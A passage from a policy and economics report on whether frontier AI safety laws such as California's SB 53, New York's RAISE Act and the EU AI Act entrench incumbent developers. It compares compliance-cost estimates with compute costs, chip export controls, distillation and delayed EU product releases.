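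Entrants have mostly solved this problem by finding a rich backer, as Moonshot did with Alibaba and Mistral with ASML. Funds belonging to several Chinese cities have invested in Z.ai. Entrants can also raise money on public markets, and Z.ai and MiniMax listed months before Anthropic did. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the cost of training was driving AI companies to list (PYMNTS, *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*, 2026).

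### Researchers

In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to some of OpenAI's staff. He had a reason to make a competitor look desperate, but most startups could not afford even a fraction of that sum. Z.ai spent $72 million on its entire staff in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Staff still cost less than compute. In the first nine months of 2025, pay made up about 15 per cent of MiniMax's expenses and compute for research 45 per cent. At Z.ai, in the first half of the year, pay made up about 23 per cent and compute for research 59 per cent. At Anthropic, staff and all other costs apart from compute came to about 30 per cent in 2025. These shares may understate how much talent matters, because the few people who have already trained a frontier model know which experiments to skip, which can save far more than their salaries.

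Incumbents can outbid most entrants for these people. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any large public technology company. But they can't easily keep everyone. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's and xAI's founding teams also came from established labs. DeepSeek relied heavily on recent graduates of Chinese universities, who were cheaper and whom American companies had not yet hired.

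Large companies can also acquire much of a startup's team at once, as Amazon did with Adept in 2024, two years before its Ergo model. Such deals help an entrant with Amazon's money enter the field and give a startup that has run short of money an exit. The supply of AI talent in the US may be tightening. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. That could hurt American newcomers or help developers elsewhere, but the figures don't separate frontier researchers from the rest.

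### Data and customers

*The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a feedback loop in which more users give a company more data, which improves its product and attracts more users. It also says that business customers complain of high switching costs, but it gives no figures for either claim.

The loop is easier to see in revenue than in data. Customers pay for the compute that trains the next model, while an entrant without customers has to raise that money from investors. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

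However, customers are not firmly locked in. Anthropic warned investors that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and that much of its revenue is not covered by long-term contracts. OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic within a year, which also suggests that large customers can switch. So far they have moved mainly between incumbents, which may reflect trust or quality as much as any difficulty in switching.

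Every developer can collect roughly the same public web pages for training data, and some researchers think the industry has nearly used them up. If they are right, private data should become more valuable. Incumbents have more of it, including records of what people ask their models to do. They also have the strongest models for generating artificial training data, although followers have found a way to share in that advantage.

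### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends the stronger "teacher" many questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own "student" on the rest. The student picks up some of what the teacher's developer learned through expensive research. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume distillation can cut training computation by up to about ten times. With a tenfold saving, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP might match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without distillation.

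Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of using Claude's answers on a large scale to build competing models. It says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers this way and have added technical safeguards to prevent it.

Safeguards against distillation seem to be working to some extent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards for the delay. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models of 2 to 3 trillion. If Z.ai is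 right, developers that are trying to catch up may still find other shortcuts when distillation becomes harder.

Limits on distillation protect incumbents from followers, and they probably affect the gap between the two more than any safety law to date. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these terms and built the safeguards themselves, and did not need a safety rule to do so. If a follower falls behind because of them, that is not evidence that safety rules entrench incumbents.

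### Export controls on chips

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, seven months before Altman's first Senate testimony. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, and their stated aim is national security. BIS (2026) said its newest rule was meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The controls apply to companies that supply or operate chips, and don't require any developer to test a model or report a risk.

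They are therefore not safety rules, although they are government rules that hinder entrants. Anyone who says that Washington shields American incumbents from competition has a fair case here, to whatever extent the controls work. It is a different case from the one against SB 53 or the EU AI Act. (The Biden administration came closer to combining the two in January 2025, with a rule that would also have controlled exports of some models' parameters. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and BIS has now rescinded most of it.)

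The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets remote access to chips. Chinese developers could not legally import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries.

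"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Mistral used five times as many chips to train Large 4. A Chinese developer therefore can't train a comparable model under the limit, and it can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, because the limit applies to their combined capacity.

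Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Singaporean company that wanted to train a frontier model would therefore face a delay that a qualifying American company in Singapore would avoid.

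Nobody has cleanly measured how far chip export controls have set Chinese developers back. Four years after the controls began, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the leading proprietary models on general tests. Mistral, which can buy Nvidia's chips freely, has done worse on such tests than Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The controls did not stop Chinese companies from getting close to the frontier, but without them those companies might have caught up or gone ahead.

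A chip shortage may have affected Moonshot's sales more than its research. Demand made the company suspend new subscriptions after releasing K3, though that much demand could have overwhelmed a startup in any country. In July 2026 Moonshot was looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips to train a much larger successor, according to Chen (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

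The remote-access rule could hurt more. People familiar with the matter told Reuters (via The Business Times) that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all overseas compute. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, more than four times K3.1 Pro's gap when its weights came out.

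All of these are forecasts, and Moonshot's describes the worst case. The rule was barely two weeks old at the start of December, and BIS could still grant licences. But there are early signs of a reaction. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen by 7 per cent since the end of October. If Chinese customers leave, compute could become cheaper for entrants elsewhere.

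The remote-access chip rule arrived between the start of European enforcement and New York's law, which will complicate any later study of safety rules. If Chinese followers fall behind next year, the chip rule will be a more obvious explanation than the safety rules. A researcher would learn more about the effects of safety rules from Mistral and Amazon, which face those rules but not the chip restrictions.

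### What the 2023 starting point rules out

In mid-2023 there were only four established frontier developers, and almost no binding safety rules applied to them. Safety rules therefore cannot explain why the market started with so few developers.

Compute alone comes close to explaining it, as the earlier formula for the number of firms a market can support shows. Suppose a serious competitor today needs a one-gigawatt data centre, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Add Anthropic's $2.9 billion of staff and other costs in 2025, and take sales of $108 billion a year, the rate at which OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in the third quarter of 2026. With the same invented margin (0.5) and required return (0.25) as before:

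*N* = (0.5 × 108) / (0.25 × 38 + 0.9 + 2.9) ≈ 4.1

The data centre makes up 78 per cent of the cost in this calculation. A $50 million compliance bill would lower *N* by less than 0.02, whereas a 10 per cent rise in the price of the data centre would lower it by about 0.27. The inputs are crude: including Google's AI sales, for example, would raise *N*. The formula also cannot account for a low-cost follower like Moonshot. But no plausible correction would make compliance matter as much as compute for a company of this size.

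This argument refutes the claim that safety rules created a concentrated market, but most critics claim that the rules will preserve one. The state of the market in 2023 isn't enough to refute that claim, because a rule that arrives later could still keep out the fifth or the eleventh competitor.

### The entrant at the margin

A small extra cost matters most to a company that expects only a small profit. Imagine 40 companies considering developing frontier AI, with expected yearly profits spaced $50 million apart, from a loss of $975 million to a gain of $975 million. Twenty of them expect a profit and would enter. A new cost of $50 million a year would deter only the one that expected to earn $25 million, while a rise of $500 million a year in the cost of compute would deter ten.

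In this example compute matters ten times as much as compliance, but compliance still removes one entrant in twenty. Forecasts at this stage are poor, so the lost company may not have been the least promising of the twenty. Few investors would have predicted that DeepSeek, a hedge fund's side project, would alarm Silicon Valley in January 2025. Compliance also matters more for a follower that has found a cheap way around the compute barrier.

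Rules can also discourage investment before they apply. Suppose investors are considering putting $1 billion into a new developer that they expect to be worth $1.3 billion. If a licensing law would make the company worthless, a 24 per cent chance of it passing is enough to stop them, because 0.76 × 1.3 is slightly less than 1. A law that only added costs and reduced the company's value by $200 million would not stop them even if it were certain to pass. Fear of licensing could therefore have deterred entrants in 2023, when Altman was calling for it, but fear of SB 53 probably could not have.

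The money investors committed suggests that any such fear was limited. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion that September, days after the legislature passed the bill and before the governor vetoed it. The bill would have covered both companies if they trained large enough models. But both had famous founders and raised money during a boom, and if an investor turned down a less famous founder because of SB 1047, there would be no public record of it. Companies do act early when a rule threatens most of a line of business, as the Asian data centres did when they began looking for new clients three months before their licensing deadline.

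## What do the rules cost, and who can afford them?

Forecasts of what a frontier developer must spend to comply with a safety rule range from about $60,000 to about $1.5 million, either for the first year or for a single model. These sums are small compared with the cost of compute, but they are a greater burden for small developers than for large ones. Most of the forecasts were for drafts that lawmakers later changed. No developer has published what it spends to comply with the EU's duties for general-purpose models or with California's SB 53, and no regulator has published a measurement. Two widely quoted figures are more alarming, but they do not concern frontier models.

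### The €400,000 and 17 per cent figures

Complying with the EU AI Act is said to cost a company up to €400,000 and to add 17 per cent to the cost of developing an AI system. Both figures go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. They finished it in April 2021, when the Act was still a proposal and contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. The study estimated the cost of the rules for "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as assessing students.

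Renda and colleagues assumed that an average product cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated €2,763 for checking its training data, €4,390 for keeping records, €3,627 for informing users, €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for making it robust and accurate. The total is €29,277, or 17 per cent of the development cost. They expected companies to do some of this work anyway and to get better at it, so they cut the estimate for 2025 by about 36 per cent, which lowers the share to 11 per cent.

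A company may also need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for keeping its products up to standard. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller warned in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that a small company with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000, or about 40 per cent of its profits. The CEPS researchers replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably reached that figure just by adding €330,000 and €71,400.

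Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the 40 per cent figure and gave the arithmetic behind it. A company with a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10 per cent earns €1 million, so a cost of €400,000 would take 40 per cent of its profits. But the company pays €330,000 of that only once, so from the second year on, maintenance would take about 7 per cent.

Mueller defended his figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), arguing that a quality management system is a real cost. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". Each position is reasonable for some companies. A startup with no such system would pay roughly Mueller's figure in its first year, and CEPS agreed that the cost matters for small firms.

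Mueller's total of €31 billion is much harder to defend. CEPS thought he had applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI, although Renda and colleagues expected only 10 per cent of systems to count as high-risk. He arrived at €10.9 billion for European businesses in 2025, whereas their own estimate for that year, including certification, was €1.5 billion. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised the Commission for omitting from its analysis some of the costs in the study it paid for, and Mueller for treating the two documents as one.

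The figures are still cited. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models", and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives 17 per cent as an upper estimate for an AI system without mentioning the high-risk category. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives a higher range, €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, but correctly applies it to small companies with high-risk products.

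Applying the figures to a frontier model gives absurd results. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4. Seventeen per cent of that would be $83 million, well over a hundred times €400,000, though both are supposed to be estimates of the burden of the same law.

Renda and colleagues thought the one-off cost of a quality management system might deter newcomers from developing high-risk systems, but would not reduce the incentive for a company that had already paid it to develop more. They cautioned against overstating this effect. The same logic applies to any rule with a large set-up cost, including rules for frontier developers.

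### An estimate for general-purpose models

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for companies that train large models. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published it in December 2023, as negotiators were settling the outline of the Act and before any European duty applied. It estimated the cost of Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which covered foundation model developers of any size. The Future Society chose this text, the strictest under negotiation, to get an upper bound.

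The estimate includes only work that Article 28b would have added to what developers already did. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumes that five extra people would spend three months on internal evaluations. Three are operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on €424,906, a salary taken from an Anthropic job advertisement. Their work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation.

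Outside evaluators cost $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus fees and the time of the developer's own staff. An evaluation takes one month for most models and three for a model at 10^26 FLOP. The probability that the developer fails and has to pay for a second evaluation rises from 10 per cent at 10^24 FLOP to 90 per cent at 10^26. Documentation and a quality management system cost a flat €360,000, of which €330,000 is Renda and colleagues' estimate for high-risk products.

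The table compares these costs with the investment needed to build each model. Some of the internal evaluation costs are this report's own calculations, based on the assumed length of the work.

| Training computation | Investment | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
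| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, investment rises about 33-fold and compliance cost only 1.7-fold. The smaller developer therefore pays a share of its investment 19 times as large. Economists call such a burden regressive. One way to express how regressive it is is to ask what power of investment the compliance cost follows:

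ln(1.7) / ln(33) ≈ 0.15

The exponent would be 1 if compliance costs rose in proportion to investment and 0 if they were fixed. With an exponent of 0.15, a developer that invests ten times as much pays only about 1.4 times as much for compliance.

A regressive cost can still be too small to matter. Suppose investors expect each project to earn 25 per cent a year before compliance. Adding €0.82 million in compliance costs to the €61 million investment lowers its return to 24.7 per cent, while the return on the largest model falls to 24.98 per cent. The gap is about 0.3 points, and few investors can forecast the return on an AI startup to within 10 points.

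The Future Society had a reason to want a low cost estimate. In the same document, it recommends stricter binding rules than negotiators were then considering for models at 10^24 FLOP, and argues that these rules would not hinder innovation. Some of its assumptions lower the estimate, but others raise it, such as paying everyone San Francisco salaries, which it says are two or three times European ones.

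The most favourable assumption is the size of the investment. The Future Society counts the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can use them for several models or rent them instead. It also assumes that every developer spends €41 million on staff, based on OpenAI's payroll in 2022. Epoch AI has since estimated that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars. If a developer spent $50 million on such a model, compliance would cost about 2 per cent of the investment instead of 0.42 per cent.

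The choice of comparison matters even more for a low-cost follower. A bill of €0.82 million would add about 16 per cent to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, but only 0.4 per cent to the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research and training compute in a year. Z.ai's total better indicates whether a company can afford to comply, because it includes the experiments before the final run.

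The assumed workload may also be too light. If proper testing and risk management took 50 people a full year, all on the higher salary, it would cost €21 million, about 15 times The Future Society's highest estimate. That is about 1 per cent of the investment in the largest model, but about 9 per cent of the investment in a model at 10^25 FLOP. An error of this size could therefore seriously affect a small entrant, while mattering little to an incumbent.

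The final Act requires less of developers of the smallest models in the table than Article 28b did. Below 10^25 FLOP, they normally have only the documentation and copyright duties, so a developer at 10^24 should pay less than €0.82 million. Above that level, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which details how to assess and reduce systemic risks. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that EU officials expect compliance to be simpler for signatories, and possibly to have lower administrative costs. The officials gave no figure, and there is no published estimate for the code comparable with The Future Society's. The code is much more detailed than Article 28b, so following it could cost more than the 2023 estimate.

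### Estimates for American laws

The main American estimates come from *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with several rules. One was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to implement the reporting duty under Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the rule.

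The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, which is 333 hours each if there were 15. ChatGPT's estimate for the first year was 280 hours, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official estimates are probably too low, as three industry groups had told the department. That may be right, but the models' estimates are weak evidence for it, because one was below the official figure for this rule and another was only slightly above it. The estimates also differ fourfold for a single reporting duty, which suggests that they were largely guesses.

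The only dollar figure from a company executive in Rinehart's article is $570,000 to $815,500 a year. That executive headed a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, and the firm was very unlikely to be training a model with 10^26 operations.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, June 2025) applies a similar method to the version of New York's RAISE Act then before the legislature. It estimates that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The first-year range is three to eight times the official figure of 333 hours for the federal rule, but the New York bill also required much more, including safety protocols and outside audits.

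*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a document that a user generated with Claude, has totals close to Rinehart's upper figures and breaks them down by task. Its authorship and accuracy are unverified, and its arithmetic is wrong. The first-year tasks add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours, but the stated total is 2,100 to 2,800. The tasks for later years add up to 800 to 1,115 hours, but the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600. The first-year tasks also include 300 to 400 hours for audits and 200 to 250 for protecting whistleblowers, neither of which New York's final law requires. Subtracting those hours would not give a reliable total, because the final law also adds quarterly risk summaries and a registration duty.

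Official figures for SB 53 cover the state's costs but not the developers'. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reported that California's justice department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to handle incident reports and enforce the law. The estimate was for a July 2025 draft, which still required annual audits from 2030.

Rinehart's hours nevertheless allow a rough calculation for SB 53, because its duties overlap heavily with New York's. Take his highest first-year figure and $395 an hour, the highest rate in his March article, which is what a contract software engineer charged:

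2,810 hours × $395 = $1.11 million

For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1.11 million is 0.22 per cent of a year's revenue. His highest estimate for later years is $632,000, or 0.13 per cent. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $1.11 million would be 0.0016 per cent of it. Relative to revenue, the cost would be about 135 times as large for the company at the threshold, but still very small.

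Using other hourly rates does not change the conclusion much. At $56.40 an hour, the blended wage that California's economists used for a privacy rule, the lowest first-year estimate is about $60,000. If specialist lawyers did all the work in the highest estimate at a hypothetical $1,000 an hour, the cost would be $2.8 million, or 0.56 per cent of the smaller company's revenue. The $50 million compliance cost used in earlier examples is about 45 times the $1.11 million estimate, so those examples favoured the critics' argument.

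### Costs the estimates leave out

None of these estimates includes the cost of delay. If a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a year, each week of delay would cost $1.9 million in sales, more than Rinehart's highest estimate at $395 an hour. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a developer wait for approval, and both let it publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. But a small company may lose time if the same few specialists have to finish both the model and the report.

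These estimates also leave out fines and lawsuits. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can seek the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In Europe, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller developers. A startup with sales of €50 million could in theory lose 30 per cent of them. If it had a 2 per cent chance of the maximum fine each year, its expected annual loss would be €300,000, almost a third of The Future Society's total estimate for a model at 10^25 FLOP.

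Security could cost more than all of the paperwork. Both state laws require a large developer to explain how it protects unreleased model parameters from theft, but neither sets a minimum level of protection. A developer has commercial reasons to guard its parameters anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of that spending is due to the laws. For audits, the Claude analysis counts the hours the developer spends dealing with an auditor, but not the auditor's fee.

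Renda and colleagues did not count the cost of outside legal advice, because it depends heavily on a company's size, expertise and preferences. They noted that small firms buy more of it, since they have fewer lawyers of their own. Unclear or unstable law makes this burden worse. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's regulator has broad power to write further rules under the RAISE Act, and that the federal government may challenge the New York and California laws. A developer could spend money preparing for duties that a court then strikes down.

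Overlapping state laws add less to compliance costs when their texts match. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical risk frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can write one set of documents for both. It still needs separate procedures for reporting incidents, because the deadlines differ. A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

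Matching texts reduce the work of complying with several states' laws. Suppose the shared documents take 1,500 hours and each state's own procedures take 300 (both figures are invented). Complying with three matching laws would take a developer 2,400 hours, but three laws that each needed separate documents would take 5,400. The extra 3,000 hours would be the same for a developer of any size, so a fragmented system would hurt small developers most.

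Large developers also have to pay a pro rata share of the operating expenses of New York's oversight office, according to DWT, and none of the estimates covers this cost. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026), and opened registration in November.

How the state divides the office's cost among developers could matter more than the total. If the office costs $10 million a year and eight developers split it equally, each would pay $1.25 million, more than the $1.11 million of compliance work calculated earlier. That would be one of the most regressive features of any frontier safety rule. Dividing the cost by revenue would not be regressive, because a company with sales of $500 million would owe only about $73,000, even if Anthropic were the only other developer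 paying.

### How much would developers do anyway?

A rule raises a developer's costs only if it requires work the developer would not otherwise have done. Rinehart quotes Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, as arguing that it would "not require many changes" at most AI companies. The law accepts a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

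*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety and security measures in the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The comparison dates from the weeks before Europe's duties for general-purpose models began, so the companies were not yet complying with binding law.

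A relevant passage doesn't prove that a company does what it describes or that its practice would satisfy a regulator, and Stelling and colleagues warn against reading their comparison as a test of legal compliance. If only five of more than a dozen companies had a relevant passage, many others may have had nothing comparable. The companies that Stelling and colleagues name include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all of which are large or rich.

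If incumbents already do most of what the rules require and entrants do not, the rules add less to an incumbent's costs than to an entrant's, even in absolute terms. Suppose full compliance takes $10 million of work a year. An incumbent that already does 90 per cent of it pays an extra $1 million, while an entrant that does 30 per cent pays an extra $7 million. The estimates above leave out this difference because they treat two developers at the same scale as starting from the same point. Supporters argue that the rules are cheap because they only codify existing practice, but that argument also gives critics some support.

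The entrant does have one advantage, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and it can adapt the parts that fit. The first companies to write such frameworks had to work out for themselves which capabilities to test and when to hold a model back. But the entrant still needs staff to carry out its framework, and testing probably costs more than writing the framework.

It is also unclear what developers would do without any prospect of regulation. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general purpose AI* notes that Anthropic's staged release of its Mythos model closely resembles what the EU's guidance recommends. Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, so it may have been following the code, its own judgement or both. Companies also wrote many of their safety frameworks after making promises to governments, and some may have hoped to prevent stricter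 laws. The cost of regulation therefore lies between an estimate that treats all existing practice as voluntary and one that attributes all of it to the rules.

### Who pays under the size exemptions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, describes thresholds as a common way to spare some organisations burdensome duties. In discussing an Indian privacy law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls uniform duties regressive and recommends keeping the heaviest for the largest companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do roughly that. The table shows how New York's RAISE Act divides duties among companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

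| Duty under the RAISE Act | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Short transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes, with risk assessments and their results |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Published risk framework with yearly review | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Registration and a share of the oversight office's costs | No | Yes |

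A smaller developer's transparency report has to include little more than a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Someone could write that in a day. Only companies with sales of more than $500 million have to produce the expensive documents, so the regressive pattern in The Future Society's figures applies only partly to the American laws.

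Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that the New York legislators' original bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, so it could have covered a developer with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. The final law's revenue test exempts such a company from the heavier duties, however much money it has raised. The revenue test is clearly better for protecting new competitors, but it leaves a gap in reducing severe risks, since a model can be dangerous before anyone pays for it.

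Costs jump when a company crosses any fixed threshold. If crossing $500 million in revenue costs the estimated $1.11 million, and a developer earns 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would need about $3.7 million of additional revenue to make up the cost. Only companies within about 0.7 per cent of the threshold would have a reason to stay below it. Even if the cost were ten times as high, a fast-growing developer would pass through the wider range in a few weeks or months.

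The exemption does not help entrants that belong to large groups, such as Amazon and xAI, but they can afford to comply. The cost is hardest to bear for independent developers that have just passed $500 million in sales and still lose money on each new generation of models. They have to raise even 0.2 per cent of revenue from investors, though they already rely on investors for their much larger compute bills.

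Europe's rules are harder on a small developer that wants to train a large model, because the systemic-risk duties have no revenue test. Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, could afford to comply under either estimate. The Future Society's estimate of €0.98 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP would be 0.06 per cent of that sum, and the hypothetical team of 50 people would cost about 1.2 per cent. A new European company with €100 million to spend would use about 1 per cent of its money under the first estimate and 21 per cent under the second. No published figures show which estimate is closer to the truth.

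## Have developers delayed, avoided or left regulated markets?

Developers have delayed or withheld many AI products in the EU since 2023. The stated reason, where there was one, was usually privacy law, and more of the well-known cases involve incumbents than entrants. There is no clear sign that any developer has kept its training just under a compute threshold or left California because of the state's safety law. Enforcement began only in the second half of 2026, and most public attention has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic.

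A developer can avoid a regional rule by not selling in the region, which is more likely to pay if it would earn little there. The Future Society estimated that complying with a strict draft of Europe's duties would cost about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. A startup that expected a profit of €600,000 from European customers before that cost would lose money by entering the market, while for a company that expected €600 million the cost would be negligible. If the duties entrench incumbents, small developers are likely to be the first to withhold their models.

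### Late and withheld releases in the EU

The table lists some of the best-known cases. All of them began before 2 August 2025, when Europe's duties for general-purpose models first applied.

| Developer and product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Anthropic, Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No law named |
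| Meta, Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
| xAI, Grok chatbot | Late 2023 | May 2024 | No law named |
| Meta, multimodal Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Withheld by its licence | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly privacy law |
| OpenAI, Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | No law named |
| Tencent, Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | Withheld by its licence | No law named |
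| OpenAI, Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No law named |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | Withheld by its licence | No law named |

Apple, which is not a frontier developer, also held back its AI features from European iPhones in June 2024 and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

Meta's decision on Llama attracted the most attention. In July 2024 the company told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the EU. Axios reported that Meta's problem was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train on its European users' public posts, but Ireland's privacy regulator had asked it to wait.

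Meta's releases in Europe support that explanation. In the same month, it released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B there, although Epoch AI estimates that training it took almost four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The larger of the two multimodal models Meta withheld probably took less than that threshold. If Meta had been worried mainly about the systemic-risk duties, it would have withheld the 405B model and released the multimodal one.

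The reason for Llama 4's EU restriction is less clear. Its licence bars companies based in the EU from building on the model, although Europeans may use products that others build with it. Privacy was a weaker reason than before, because Meta resumed its plans to train on Europeans' posts in the month Llama 4 was released. Meta may have acted partly in anticipation of the AI Act, whose duties were only four months away. Whatever the reason, the exclusion sent European companies that wanted an open-weight model to Meta's rivals, including Mistral and Alibaba.

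The table includes two challengers to the incumbents, xAI and the Chinese technology company Tencent. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, by contrast, published weights that Europeans could download and use. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, but the order concerned its chatbot and did not affect the weights. The comparison is fair for well-known companies but much weaker for small ones, because journalists rarely notice when an obscure developer never offers its model in Europe.

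Lawyers have expected further delays since the duties began. Slaughter and May warned in September 2026 that the Act could keep some features or whole products from European customers, but it did not name any product that the Act had already kept out. The firm said that running a different model for each region takes a lot of computing capacity. A developer that has to change the model itself therefore has a strong reason either to make the change everywhere or to stay out of the region.

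Anthropic marks text from its models with a hidden statistical pattern worldwide, a decision it linked to the AI Act. The Act's marking requirement is not a frontier safety rule, and the law firm suspects that Anthropic applied the change everywhere partly to save computing capacity. But European law still changed the product that Anthropic's American customers received, and a count of withheld releases would not include that effect.

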